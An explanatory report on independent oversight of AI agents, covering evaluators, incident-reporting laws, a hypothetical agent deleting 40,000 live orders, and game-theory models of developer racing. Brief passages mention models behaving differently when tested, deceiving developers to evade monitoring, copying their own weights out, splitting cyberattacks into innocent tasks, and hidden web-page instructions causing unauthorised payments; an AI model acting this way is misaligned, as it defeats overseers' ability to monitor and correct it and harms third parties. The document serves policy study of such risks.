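# Independent oversight bodies for AI agents: the arguments, the proposals and the evidence

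## What an oversight body for AI agents would do

An oversight body for AI agents sets rules for them, checks the companies that build and run them, or enforces rules on those companies. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using software, accounts or other tools, with little human supervision. The companies that train the underlying models have so far done most of the checking themselves. Researchers, officials and some of the companies now want outsiders to take over part of that work, and by late 2026 a few outside organisations had begun working inside the largest developers. The proposals differ on who the outsiders should be, which tasks they should take on and what powers they should have.

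### How an agent differs from a chatbot

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the example of booking an overseas holiday. Suppose a user gives a single instruction to book a week abroad in May for two people, within a set budget. Software passes the instruction to a language model, which writes a plan to pick a destination, find flights and a hotel, and check whether the travellers need visas. The model then writes a command, such as a search on an airline's website. The software runs the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes the next command. This cycle may repeat dozens of times, with a stored record of dates and prices so that the hotel matches the flights. Kolt groups these additions to the bare model, which developers call "scaffolding", under planning, memory and tool use.

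When the agent reaches the payment page, whether it needs the user's approval to buy depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025, records that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval at checkout, while Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, needed no further approval once the user had started it. The task is complete after payment, and the user may have bought the tickets without ever seeing the airline's website.

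A chatbot given the same request would list flights and hotels and leave the booking to the user. Kolt describes this as the difference between a "copilot" and an "autopilot", and it changes the kind of harm to expect. An agent can run a phishing campaign, sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to do it. The people who receive the messages have no dealings with the user or the developer and no chance to refuse the risk.

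The line between the two is not sharp, since many products now do both. To be included in Staufer and colleagues' catalogue, an agent had to carry out most of a task without continuous instructions, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls in a row, be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with vague instructions across a range of tasks.

### The parties

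The holiday booking involves at least four parties. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. A deployer, perhaps a travel company, runs it as an agent. The user gives the instruction. The airline owns a system that the agent uses, and usually has no agreement with any of the others. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT Agent on its own model.

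Responsibility for an agent gets harder to trace as more companies are involved in making it. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a tool called Breeze that customers use to build their own agents on OpenAI's models. The customer decides whether an agent needs approval for its actions, and some Breeze agents run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model, so neither sees the whole system. Owners of outside systems also object to how some agents behave, as when Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because its agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's site.

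An oversight body therefore has to choose which part of the chain to oversee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) chooses the frontier developers, arguing that they control the basic capabilities of everything built on their models. That choice has some support from the market at the end of 2025, when nearly all the agents in the catalogue ran on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. But a body that looked only at developers would miss what a HubSpot customer does with the approval setting, and the paper accepts that high-risk contexts need their own checks.

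### The tasks

"Oversight" covers several jobs that need different skills and powers. CSIRO's *Independent Oversight*, a short guide from Australia's national science agency, describes a board of experts who review plans, monitor systems continuously and analyse failures and near misses. Proposals for AI agents go further, and the strongest would let an oversight body keep a product off the market.

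| Task | What the overseer does | In the case of the holiday agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | States in advance what developers, deployers or agents must do | Requires approval before an agent spends money |
| Testing | Runs a model or agent on chosen tasks and measures the results | Hides instructions in a mock hotel page and counts how often the agent follows them |
| Auditing | Checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public evidence | Reads internal records to see whether the approval step worked for every customer |
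| Collecting incident reports | Gathers accounts of agents that caused harm or acted outside their permissions | Takes reports of unauthorised bookings from travellers, airlines and the developer |
| Investigating | Establishes how a particular incident happened | Reconstructs from logs why an agent paid twice |
| Licensing | Grants or withdraws permission to operate | Lets only approved companies offer agents that make payments |
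| Stopping a release | Orders a company to hold back or withdraw a model or agent | Keeps a new version off the market until the developer fixes a fault |
| Coordinating | Joins up the standards, reports and findings of other overseers | Passes news of one fault to the regulators of payments and of air travel |

Few institutions do all of this, and some respected ones do very little of it. The International Organization for Standardization writes standards for many industries, but according to ISO's *Conformity assessment* page it neither certifies nor assesses anyone. A company that wants a certificate must go to a separate certification body. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002, has different powers. Brundage and colleagues write that it sets standards for audits of public companies, registers and inspects the accounting firms that do the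 audits, and disciplines firms that misbehave. They suggest the board as a possible model for AI, in which an overseer would watch the auditors.

Coordination can also be a body's only function. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), founded in November 2024, brings together nine countries and the European Union to develop common methods for evaluating advanced AI. Agreed methods are useful to regulators, but the network is not itself a regulator.

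### First-, second- and third-party checking

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards organisations, classifies checks by who performs them. A first-party check comes from the product's provider, as when OpenAI tests its own agent. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a travel company trying out the agent before offering it to customers. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product, such as an unconnected laboratory.

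Under these definitions, an outside consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, so hiring outsiders does not by itself make a check independent. ISO/IEC list regulators who protect consumers as an example of the second party, because they act for users. Writers on AI policy usually use "third party" more loosely, to mean anyone outside the developer. Brundage and colleagues, for example, count testing by two government offices, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as third-party assessment.

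First-party checking can be more than a formality. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out how a developer might appoint a chief audit executive and bring in outside specialists where its own staff fall short. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of frontier developers, argues that third-party assessment can complement internal safety processes but cannot replace them, since internal teams know their systems best. That point is fair, but it does not address the concern Brundage and colleagues raise that the people who judge whether a system is safe enough work for a company that wants to release it on time.

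Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents they studied, and no information about it for 23. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, so they may have missed some unpublished testing.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

A test measures how a system behaves under chosen conditions, while an audit gathers evidence on whether a company meets a given requirement or claim. ISO/IEC add that the requirements must exist before the audit begins.

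Suppose testers run the holiday agent a thousand times and it asks for approval before every payment. They have learned how that version of the agent behaves on those tasks, but not whether the developer runs a version without the approval step internally, whether anyone reads the alerts when something goes wrong, or whether a manager overruled the safety team the week before release. An auditor would look for those things in records and interviews. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one part in isolation and draw conclusions about the whole.

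Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies the point to the usual practice of giving outsiders a finished model shortly before release. Apollo, which evaluates models for developers, argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, during internal deployment, when a developer uses the model inside the company. Many risks also depend on the controls around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where it runs. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem called evaluation awareness.

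Testing is still necessary. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examining the model gives the most direct view of dangerous capabilities, while examining systems and governance gives broader and longer-lasting coverage. But a developer can test the model alone and never test it with the tools and permissions that make it an agent. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety documents for only four of the 30 products they studied.

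### What independence consists of

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and distinguish it from impartiality, which means objectivity about the result. An evaluator can be sincere and still depend on a company that can end its work at any time. In disputes over AI, independence covers ownership, money, access, freedom to publish and power to compel.

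There is little disagreement about ownership. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that developers neither own nor govern evaluators.

Financial independence is harder to secure. The AI Evaluator Forum letter bars evaluators from having other significant business with the developer and from accepting payment that depends on their findings, but it would still allow the company under examination to pay them a flat fee. Brundage and colleagues want more protection: disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and research into other ways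 to pay auditors.

Access matters because outsiders can confirm very little from public information. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and it has instead begun giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Outside evaluators with this kind of access are called embedded evaluators. Their access varies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged employee-level access in September 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors that November fell short of the pledge.

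Whether anyone else learns what an evaluator found depends on its freedom to publish. SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's when the results are suitable for disclosure, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

Evaluators mostly lack the power to compel developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A statute can partly change this. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries. The developer still commissions the audit, however, so the question of the auditor's funding remains.

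Personal ties don't fit neatly under any of these headings. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for being close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. CSIRO identifies conflicts of interest and a shortage of qualified experts as the two weak points of independent oversight, and in a field this small, reducing one may well worsen the other.

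### The positions

The Frontier Model Forum would rely mainly on developers' internal safety processes and add outside assessment. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want every frontier developer to embed independent evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) supports the practice but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence decisions. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, because they doubt that governments can hire enough experts or move fast enough to do the audits themselves. In a related design, government would license independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check developers against public standards. Others want a public authority that can stop a release whether or not the developer agrees. Some people who fear AI also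 distrust the evaluators, and *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluation has ended up helping the AI companies. These camps disagree about whether developers find and report their own agents' failures, whether a checker can stay independent of a company that pays it or grants it access, and how much of what agents do any outsider can see. They also draw different lessons from aviation, finance and other industries with long experience of oversight, and they dispute whether a new institution is needed to coordinate the many groups already working on agents.

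## How oversight of AI agents is divided among separate groups today

At the end of 2026, companies, charities, public offices and standards groups each do some of the oversight of AI agents, and few of them have to tell the others what they find.

| Group | Main task | Power over companies | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own safety teams | Test models and agents, watch for misuse, investigate failures | Whatever management gives them | Their management; the company owes any report to regulators |
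| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR | Test models and examine safety practices | None beyond their agreement with the developer | The developer, and the public where the agreement allows |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Test models and develop testing methods | They work largely through cooperation | The governments they belong to |
| International network of testing institutes | Agrees on methods of evaluation | None | Nobody, though it publishes guidance |
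| CAISI's agent standards initiative | Writes guidelines and studies agent security | None; the guidelines are voluntary | Nobody |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Hosts shared software that connects agents to tools | Control of its own projects | Its members |
| Insurers | Cover losses and price the risk | Can refuse cover or attach conditions | Their policyholders |
| Public incident databases | Collect accounts of AI failures, largely from the news | None | The public, by design |
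| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives reports of the gravest incidents and summaries of large developers' internal risk assessments | The state's Attorney General can seek penalties | Legislature and governor, in a yearly anonymised summary |
| New York's new AI office | The same, from January 2027 | Can write rules; the Attorney General can seek penalties | Governor and legislature, yearly from 2028 |
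| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them | Can demand information and inspect | The European Commission, of which it is part |
| National authorities in the EU | Supervise most high-risk AI systems | Can order corrections | The European Commission, about serious incidents |

Technical knowledge and legal power mostly belong to different groups. METR's staff may see a developer's internal records but cannot order it to do anything. California's emergency office has legal power but receives only reports of disasters and a few near-disasters, along with summaries, normally every three months, of large developers' assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Insurers may learn in detail how an agent caused a loss when they settle a claim, and they can refuse to cover agents that spend money without approval. But they have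 a commercial reason to keep what they learn private, because loss data helps them set prices.

### The testing institutes and their network

CAISI was formerly the US AI Safety Institute. *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes CAISI as the US government's main contact for companies that want testing and joint research on commercial AI. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, began joint testing under a memorandum of understanding. Two offices can therefore share work without a body above them, as long as both governments want to.

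The international network was an attempt to do this on a larger scale. Shortly before its first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo advised it in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) to choose subjects where the institutes could achieve more together than separately. They suggested seeking agreement on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers state how they will manage severe risks. The network has since concentrated on measurement. In December 2025 it dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation.

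The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, about 20 months after the network was founded. It advises third-party evaluators on tests graded by software, often by a second language model. It recommends that evaluators define what they mean to measure before they start, compare the automatic grades with human judgements on a sample, and try to draw out a model's best performance, because a clumsy prompt can make a capable model look weak.

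The guidance excludes tests of agents, which raise further problems, including the reliability of the agent from run to run, the design of the scaffolding and the set-up of the sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the agent can do no real damage. The network says that many of its practices apply to agents anyway and refers readers to work by METR and others. The guidance also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It is a sensible starting point for new evaluators, but following it would not show whether an agent is safe to connect to a payment system.

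UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members meeting in Seoul discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents and will give agents particular attention in further guidance. Individual institutes have also published their own advice. Singapore's covers testing whole systems rather than models alone, and France's covers what to test first when time and computing power are short. Canada's advice appears in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. It makes the non-binding recommendation that evaluators state their aims and methods openly but withhold details that would help an attacker, such as successful ways around a model's safeguards.

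### Standards and protocols for agents

In February 2026 CAISI began a separate effort on agents. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, sets out plans for voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols, and research into how agents can prove their identity. The stated aims are for people to adopt agents with confidence, for agents to work securely for their users, and for the United States to keep its technological lead. An office with these aims has reasons to care about safety, since insecure agents would put buyers off, but promoting the adoption of agents is a different job from policing them.

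Some respondents want NIST to go further. BBB National Programs' *Advancing Security and Accountability in Agentic AI Systems* asks policymakers to recognise independent third-party checks on agents and to turn broad principles into measurable standards, such as when a human must approve an action. The organisation runs certification and dispute-resolution schemes and offers its own services for the purpose, so it would gain if NIST agreed.

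Much of the practical standard-setting happens elsewhere, including at the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. It took over three technologies from their developers: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect a model to outside tools and data; Block's goose, an open-source agent; and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a file format for giving instructions to coding agents. Decisions about such software can matter a good deal for safety. For example, if a protocol marks which commands delete data, every product that uses it can ask for approval before running one.

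The companies that build agents make the decisions at the Agentic AI Foundation. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists its top-tier members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each of the eight has one seat on the technical committee that reviews new projects, according to the foundation. This arrangement is usefully neutral among competing firms, but it is a form of self-governance and has no power over a company that uses the foundation's software carelessly.

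### Who must report an incident

California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and New York will do so from January 2027. Regulators are meant to learn what has actually gone wrong from incident reports. Four sets of incident-reporting duties matter most for agents, and two of them were not fully working in early December 2026.

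| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from reasonable belief; the same 24-hour rule | Starts 1 January 2027 |
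| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 15 days in most cases, sooner for deaths and critical infrastructure | Little practical effect before December 2027 |

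The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
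- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. In that incident, a model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evade control. Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident can occur without harming anyone, so the law covers near misses only in that category.

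SB 53 may cover few companies. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers in late January 2026. The true number is probably higher now, because developers often keep their computing figures private and models have grown since.

New York uses the same definitions but a shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, developers must report within 72 hours of either determining that an incident has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. All large developers must also share the cost of running the new office. According to *New York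 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the final version in March 2026, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

The European rules cover much smaller harms. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show how they will comply, sets the deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four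 weeks, and a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

Signatories must also look for incidents they did not witness, in police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and must tell the firms and people who use their models about any direct channels for reporting. These duties are now backed to some extent by the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which include demanding information, access to models and recalls. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* dates these powers to 2 August 2026.

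Article 73 of the EU AI Act was meant to cover companies that turn models into products. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to the first three sections of the Act's chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, the duty to report began in August 2026 as planned, but it seems to have little to apply to because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are still on hold.

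The reporting rules mostly do not cover smaller failures. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that the Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident", and does not require reports of the latter. The code asks signatories to include patterns of near misses in their reports, but only when these are relevant to a serious incident.

### An accident involving four companies

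In this hypothetical case, Company A, a frontier developer in California, sells access to its model in Europe and has signed the EU code. Company C sells a tool that lets agents log in to other firms' ordering systems. Company B, a Dutch bookkeeping service, combines the two into an agent that compares its clients' orders with their suppliers' records. One night the agent finds duplicate entries in the system of D, a Dutch wholesaler. C's tool wrongly labels D's live database as a test copy, and B has switched off approval for changes to test copies. The agent deletes 40,000 genuine orders. D loses two days of trade, worth about €400,000, and nobody is hurt.

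D finds out first, when its orders disappear, and traces the deletion to B's account. B checks its logs, finds the false label and turns the approval step back on. B will probably complain to C. It has less reason to contact A, because the model followed its instructions using the information it had, although a more careful model might have checked before deleting so much. A's records may show only an ordinary clean-up job.

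California would receive no report, because B and C are not frontier developers, and A's model caused no death, injury or billion-dollar loss and deceived nobody. New York's law would not require a report in January either. Europe's code requires A to report serious harm to property within 15 days if its model's involvement led to the harm, even indirectly. That duty applies only if A hears of the accident, and A might reasonably decide that two days of lost trade is not "serious harm to property". The code requires A to tell B about any direct reporting channel, but B does not have to use it. An agent that compares orders is also unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 73 probably would not require a report, even after 2027.

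Other people may learn some of what happened. B's insurer will ask questions if B makes a claim. If the orders held personal data, D may have to notify a data-protection authority, which will focus more on the data than on the model. The accident will be recorded in a public database if a journalist hears of it. CAISI's guideline writers and the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol would benefit from knowing that a tool can mislabel a live system, but nobody is required to tell them.

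Therefore only B learns from the accident, or B and C if B complains and C corrects the label for all its customers. Another company that pairs A's model with a different faulty tool could repeat the accident.

Changing one detail would change who is notified. National authorities supervise this agent because B built it on A's model. If A had built the agent itself, the AI Office would supervise it. Orrick explains that the July amendments gave the office sole charge of systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and that the office will receive serious incident reports about them. If D supplied a hospital and a patient came to harm, A might have to report to California within 15 days, depending on whether a mislabelled tool counts as "loss of control", which the statute does not define.

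### One body or many

In *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of international agreements on trade, security and the environment to compare a central institution with several separate ones. They were writing about relations between states, before today's AI agents existed, but most of their points also apply to overseeing agents. They argued that a central institution would bring political weight and efficiency, but could be slow and brittle and have difficulty getting many parties to accept demanding rules. It might also stop companies or states from choosing whichever forum suited them best, though they thought such choice could sometimes do good and that separate institutions could organise themselves.

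The opposite position is polycentric governance, in which many overlapping centres of authority watch and correct one another. Elinor Ostrom, the political economist most associated with the idea, and her colleagues found that large, centralised police departments in American cities did not outperform small ones in similar neighbourhoods. This finding supports polycentric oversight of AI agents only loosely, because residents can judge their local police fairly well, but few people can judge how an AI developer tests its agents.

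Companies complain most readily about duplicated work, which looks modest so far in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. A developer can file the same document in both states, and can meet both deadlines for reporting incidents by working to the shorter one. Both laws also allow regulators to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. Wiley nonetheless calls New York's law "another unique state standard", in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. Both firms advise clients on compliance, and neither estimates what the second set of rules costs.

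Europe provides firmer evidence that overlap can hurt. Legislators considered the clash between the AI Act and older product-safety laws so serious that they exempted machinery from the Act's full high-risk duties and told the Commission to request unified technical standards that would satisfy both sets of rules. Missing standards also helped delay the high-risk duties, which are 16 months late. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records that members voted by 423 to 57 to postpone them so that standards and support could be ready. The delay can be read as a result of dividing the work, since one body wrote the law and others had to write the standards. But the AI Act is also the most centralised AI law in the world, so the delay can also be read as evidence against centralisation.

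The network of institutes has also been slow. Ten members took 20 months to agree on guidance for the easier kind of testing, and a world body with power over companies would need agreement on far more contentious matters.

Advocates of a central body worry more about gaps in oversight than about duplication. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) argue in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* that very few rules govern how agents interact, and that agents that pass safety tests individually can still do harm together, for instance by splitting a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks. They compare agents to ships, which broadcast their position and owner, and call for registries and centralised incident reporting. Their article appeared before California and New York enacted their laws, but neither law fills the gap they describe, as the case of company D suggests.

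There is little documented evidence so far that developers choose the laxest overseer for incident reporting, though it remains a concern. New York's law applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its headquarters. The risk is greater where developers choose who checks them, as they do with most outside evaluators.

The best argument for having several overseers is that one may fail or change course. After a change of administration, the US AI Safety Institute was renamed without the word "safety", and its successor's programme for agents now has American dominance among its goals. The British institute and the others did not have to follow. If there were only one institute for the whole world, and it made the same change or came under the influence of the companies it oversaw, there would be no other overseer to notice.

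Separate regimes also let people compare different rules. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, New York will give them 72 hours, and the EU sets the deadline according to the type of harm. In a few years it may be clear whether faster reports are useful or merely incomplete, but only if someone can see the results, and both states keep individual reports confidential.

A narrower option would be to centralise information and leave authority where it is. One clearing house could take reports of agent failures from anyone, including B and D in the invented case, and pass them to whichever developer, regulator or standards group could act. Even this would involve awkward choices about scope. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, covers harms to safety and rights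 but leaves out attacks on AI systems by outsiders, while acknowledging that the two can be related. With agents they often are. For example, an attacker's hidden instruction on a web page can lead to an accident in which the agent makes an unauthorised payment. A clearing house would also attract attackers, because it would hold a list of faults that developers had not yet fixed.

Nobody appears to have measured how many accidents recur because oversight is fragmented, which is the figure that matters most. The best evidence would be a set of similar failures at different companies, with dates showing that a warning from the first could have prevented the rest. No official collection of that kind exists for agents. The entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in California's register of official reports gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first yearly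 summary of critical safety incidents. Few events meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so the summary may contain almost nothing.

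## The case for an institution outside the developers

Supporters of an outside body think the public can't rely on developers to police themselves. If it could, gaps between overseers would matter less. Most of the supporters' reasons would apply to any industry that rushes risky products to market, but one is specific to agents.

### Conflict of interest

A developer's safety staff work for a company that wants to release on time, which can affect their judgement even if they are honest. Test results are often ambiguous, and staff can easily interpret them optimistically when a rival's product is already on sale.

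Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an article by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, cites a pledge in Anthropic's safety policy from 2023 to 2025 not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped most of the pledge, and its chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That may have been a reasonable judgement, but only Anthropic could decide whether to keep its promise. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts AI companies themselves among the risks of AI, because they control the data centres and the expertise and could influence huge numbers of users.

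Developers can answer that they have the most to lose from a dangerous product, since failures drive away customers and staff and lead to lawsuits. This argument is good for faults customers notice, such as an agent booking the wrong flights. It is weaker for rare disasters, because a company can go years without one and conclude that its checks are adequate. It is weaker still when someone other than the developer bears the loss.

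### Harm to people who are not customers

An agent can serve its user perfectly and still hurt other people. In Kolt's example, an agent running an online shop raises its owner's profits through unfair price discrimination, or by buying goods that do serious environmental damage. Economists call such harms externalities. The owner has no reason to complain about them and the developer loses no sales, so the commercial pressure that makes a booking agent accurate doesn't prevent them. A wholesaler whose orders vanish because of a stranger's agent isn't the developer's customer, so it can't take its business elsewhere.

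The law can already make those responsible for harming strangers pay for the damage. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who believes the commission could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for harm. If developers and deployers expected to pay for all the damage they caused, they would have a reason to take care without a new supervisor. That is probably enough for a few hundred thousand euros of lost orders, provided the victim can show whose agent was at fault. Liability does not work when the damage exceeds what the company could pay, or when the loss is spread across so many people that nobody sues. A body that investigated accidents could also complement liability by making lawsuits easier to win.

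### Competition as a game

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

A simple game shows how that pressure works. Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. The illustrative numbers are each developer's long-run gain, with A's listed first.

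| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Going fast is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both go fast and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and good intentions do not solve it, because a developer that is careful alone gets 1, the worst result in the table.

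If an outside body imposes a fine of 2 on any developer that goes fast, going fast yields 2 instead of 4 against a careful rival, and 0 instead of 2 against a fast one. Being careful yields 3 against a careful rival and 1 against a fast one, so it is the better choice either way.

That assumes the body catches every breach. If it catches a breach with probability *p*, the expected fine is 2*p*. Against a careful rival, being careful is better when 3 > 4 − 2*p*. Against a fast one, it is better when 1 > 2 − 2*p*. Both conditions reduce to *p* > 1/2, so the fine works only if the body catches a breach more than half the time. A larger fine can make up for weaker inspection. With a fine of 10, the body would need to catch only more than one breach in ten. But real fines have limits, and New York's top penalty of $3 million for failing to report would be small for a developer that earns billions.

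The result assumes that the body can tell careful developers from fast ones, does not fine careful ones by mistake, and can fine both companies wherever they are based. It depends even more on the order of the payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios based on game theory, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma but the adoption of safe practices as a "stag hunt", in which each side prefers to be careful if the other is. Changing the 4 in the table to 2.5 turns the game into a stag hunt. Fines would then be unnecessary, because each developer would only need good evidence that its rival was being careful.

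The developers may also gain nothing from joint restraint. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe companies earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each, but unsafe choices add to a company's risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, two companies that are always safe can expect 59 each, and two that are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Both are therefore better off staying safe only if the risk of losing everything is above about 13%. Companies that believe their own risk is lower, or that the public would bear most of it, would have no reason to want an overseer.

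Real developers also interact repeatedly and can respond to each other. This makes restraint possible without an outside body, but does not guarantee it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a formal model in which the leading company can race to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pause until that research or its rival catches up. If the others follow the matching strategy, no company gains by departing from it. But the model has another stable outcome in which every company races, even when safety research progresses quickly.

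Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the market already rewards care. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. To add this effect to the game, suppose that whenever one developer is careful and the other is fast, recruits and customers worth *b* move from the fast one to the careful one. Going fast against a careful rival then yields 4 − *b*, and being careful against a fast one yields 1 + *b*. If *b* is greater than 1, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, even without a fine. Amodei's only evidence that the effect is this strong is personal experience, and Amodei also says that commercial pressure towards carelessness is "very real". Anthropic's abandoned pledge suggests that in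 early 2026 *b* was too small for at least one important practice.

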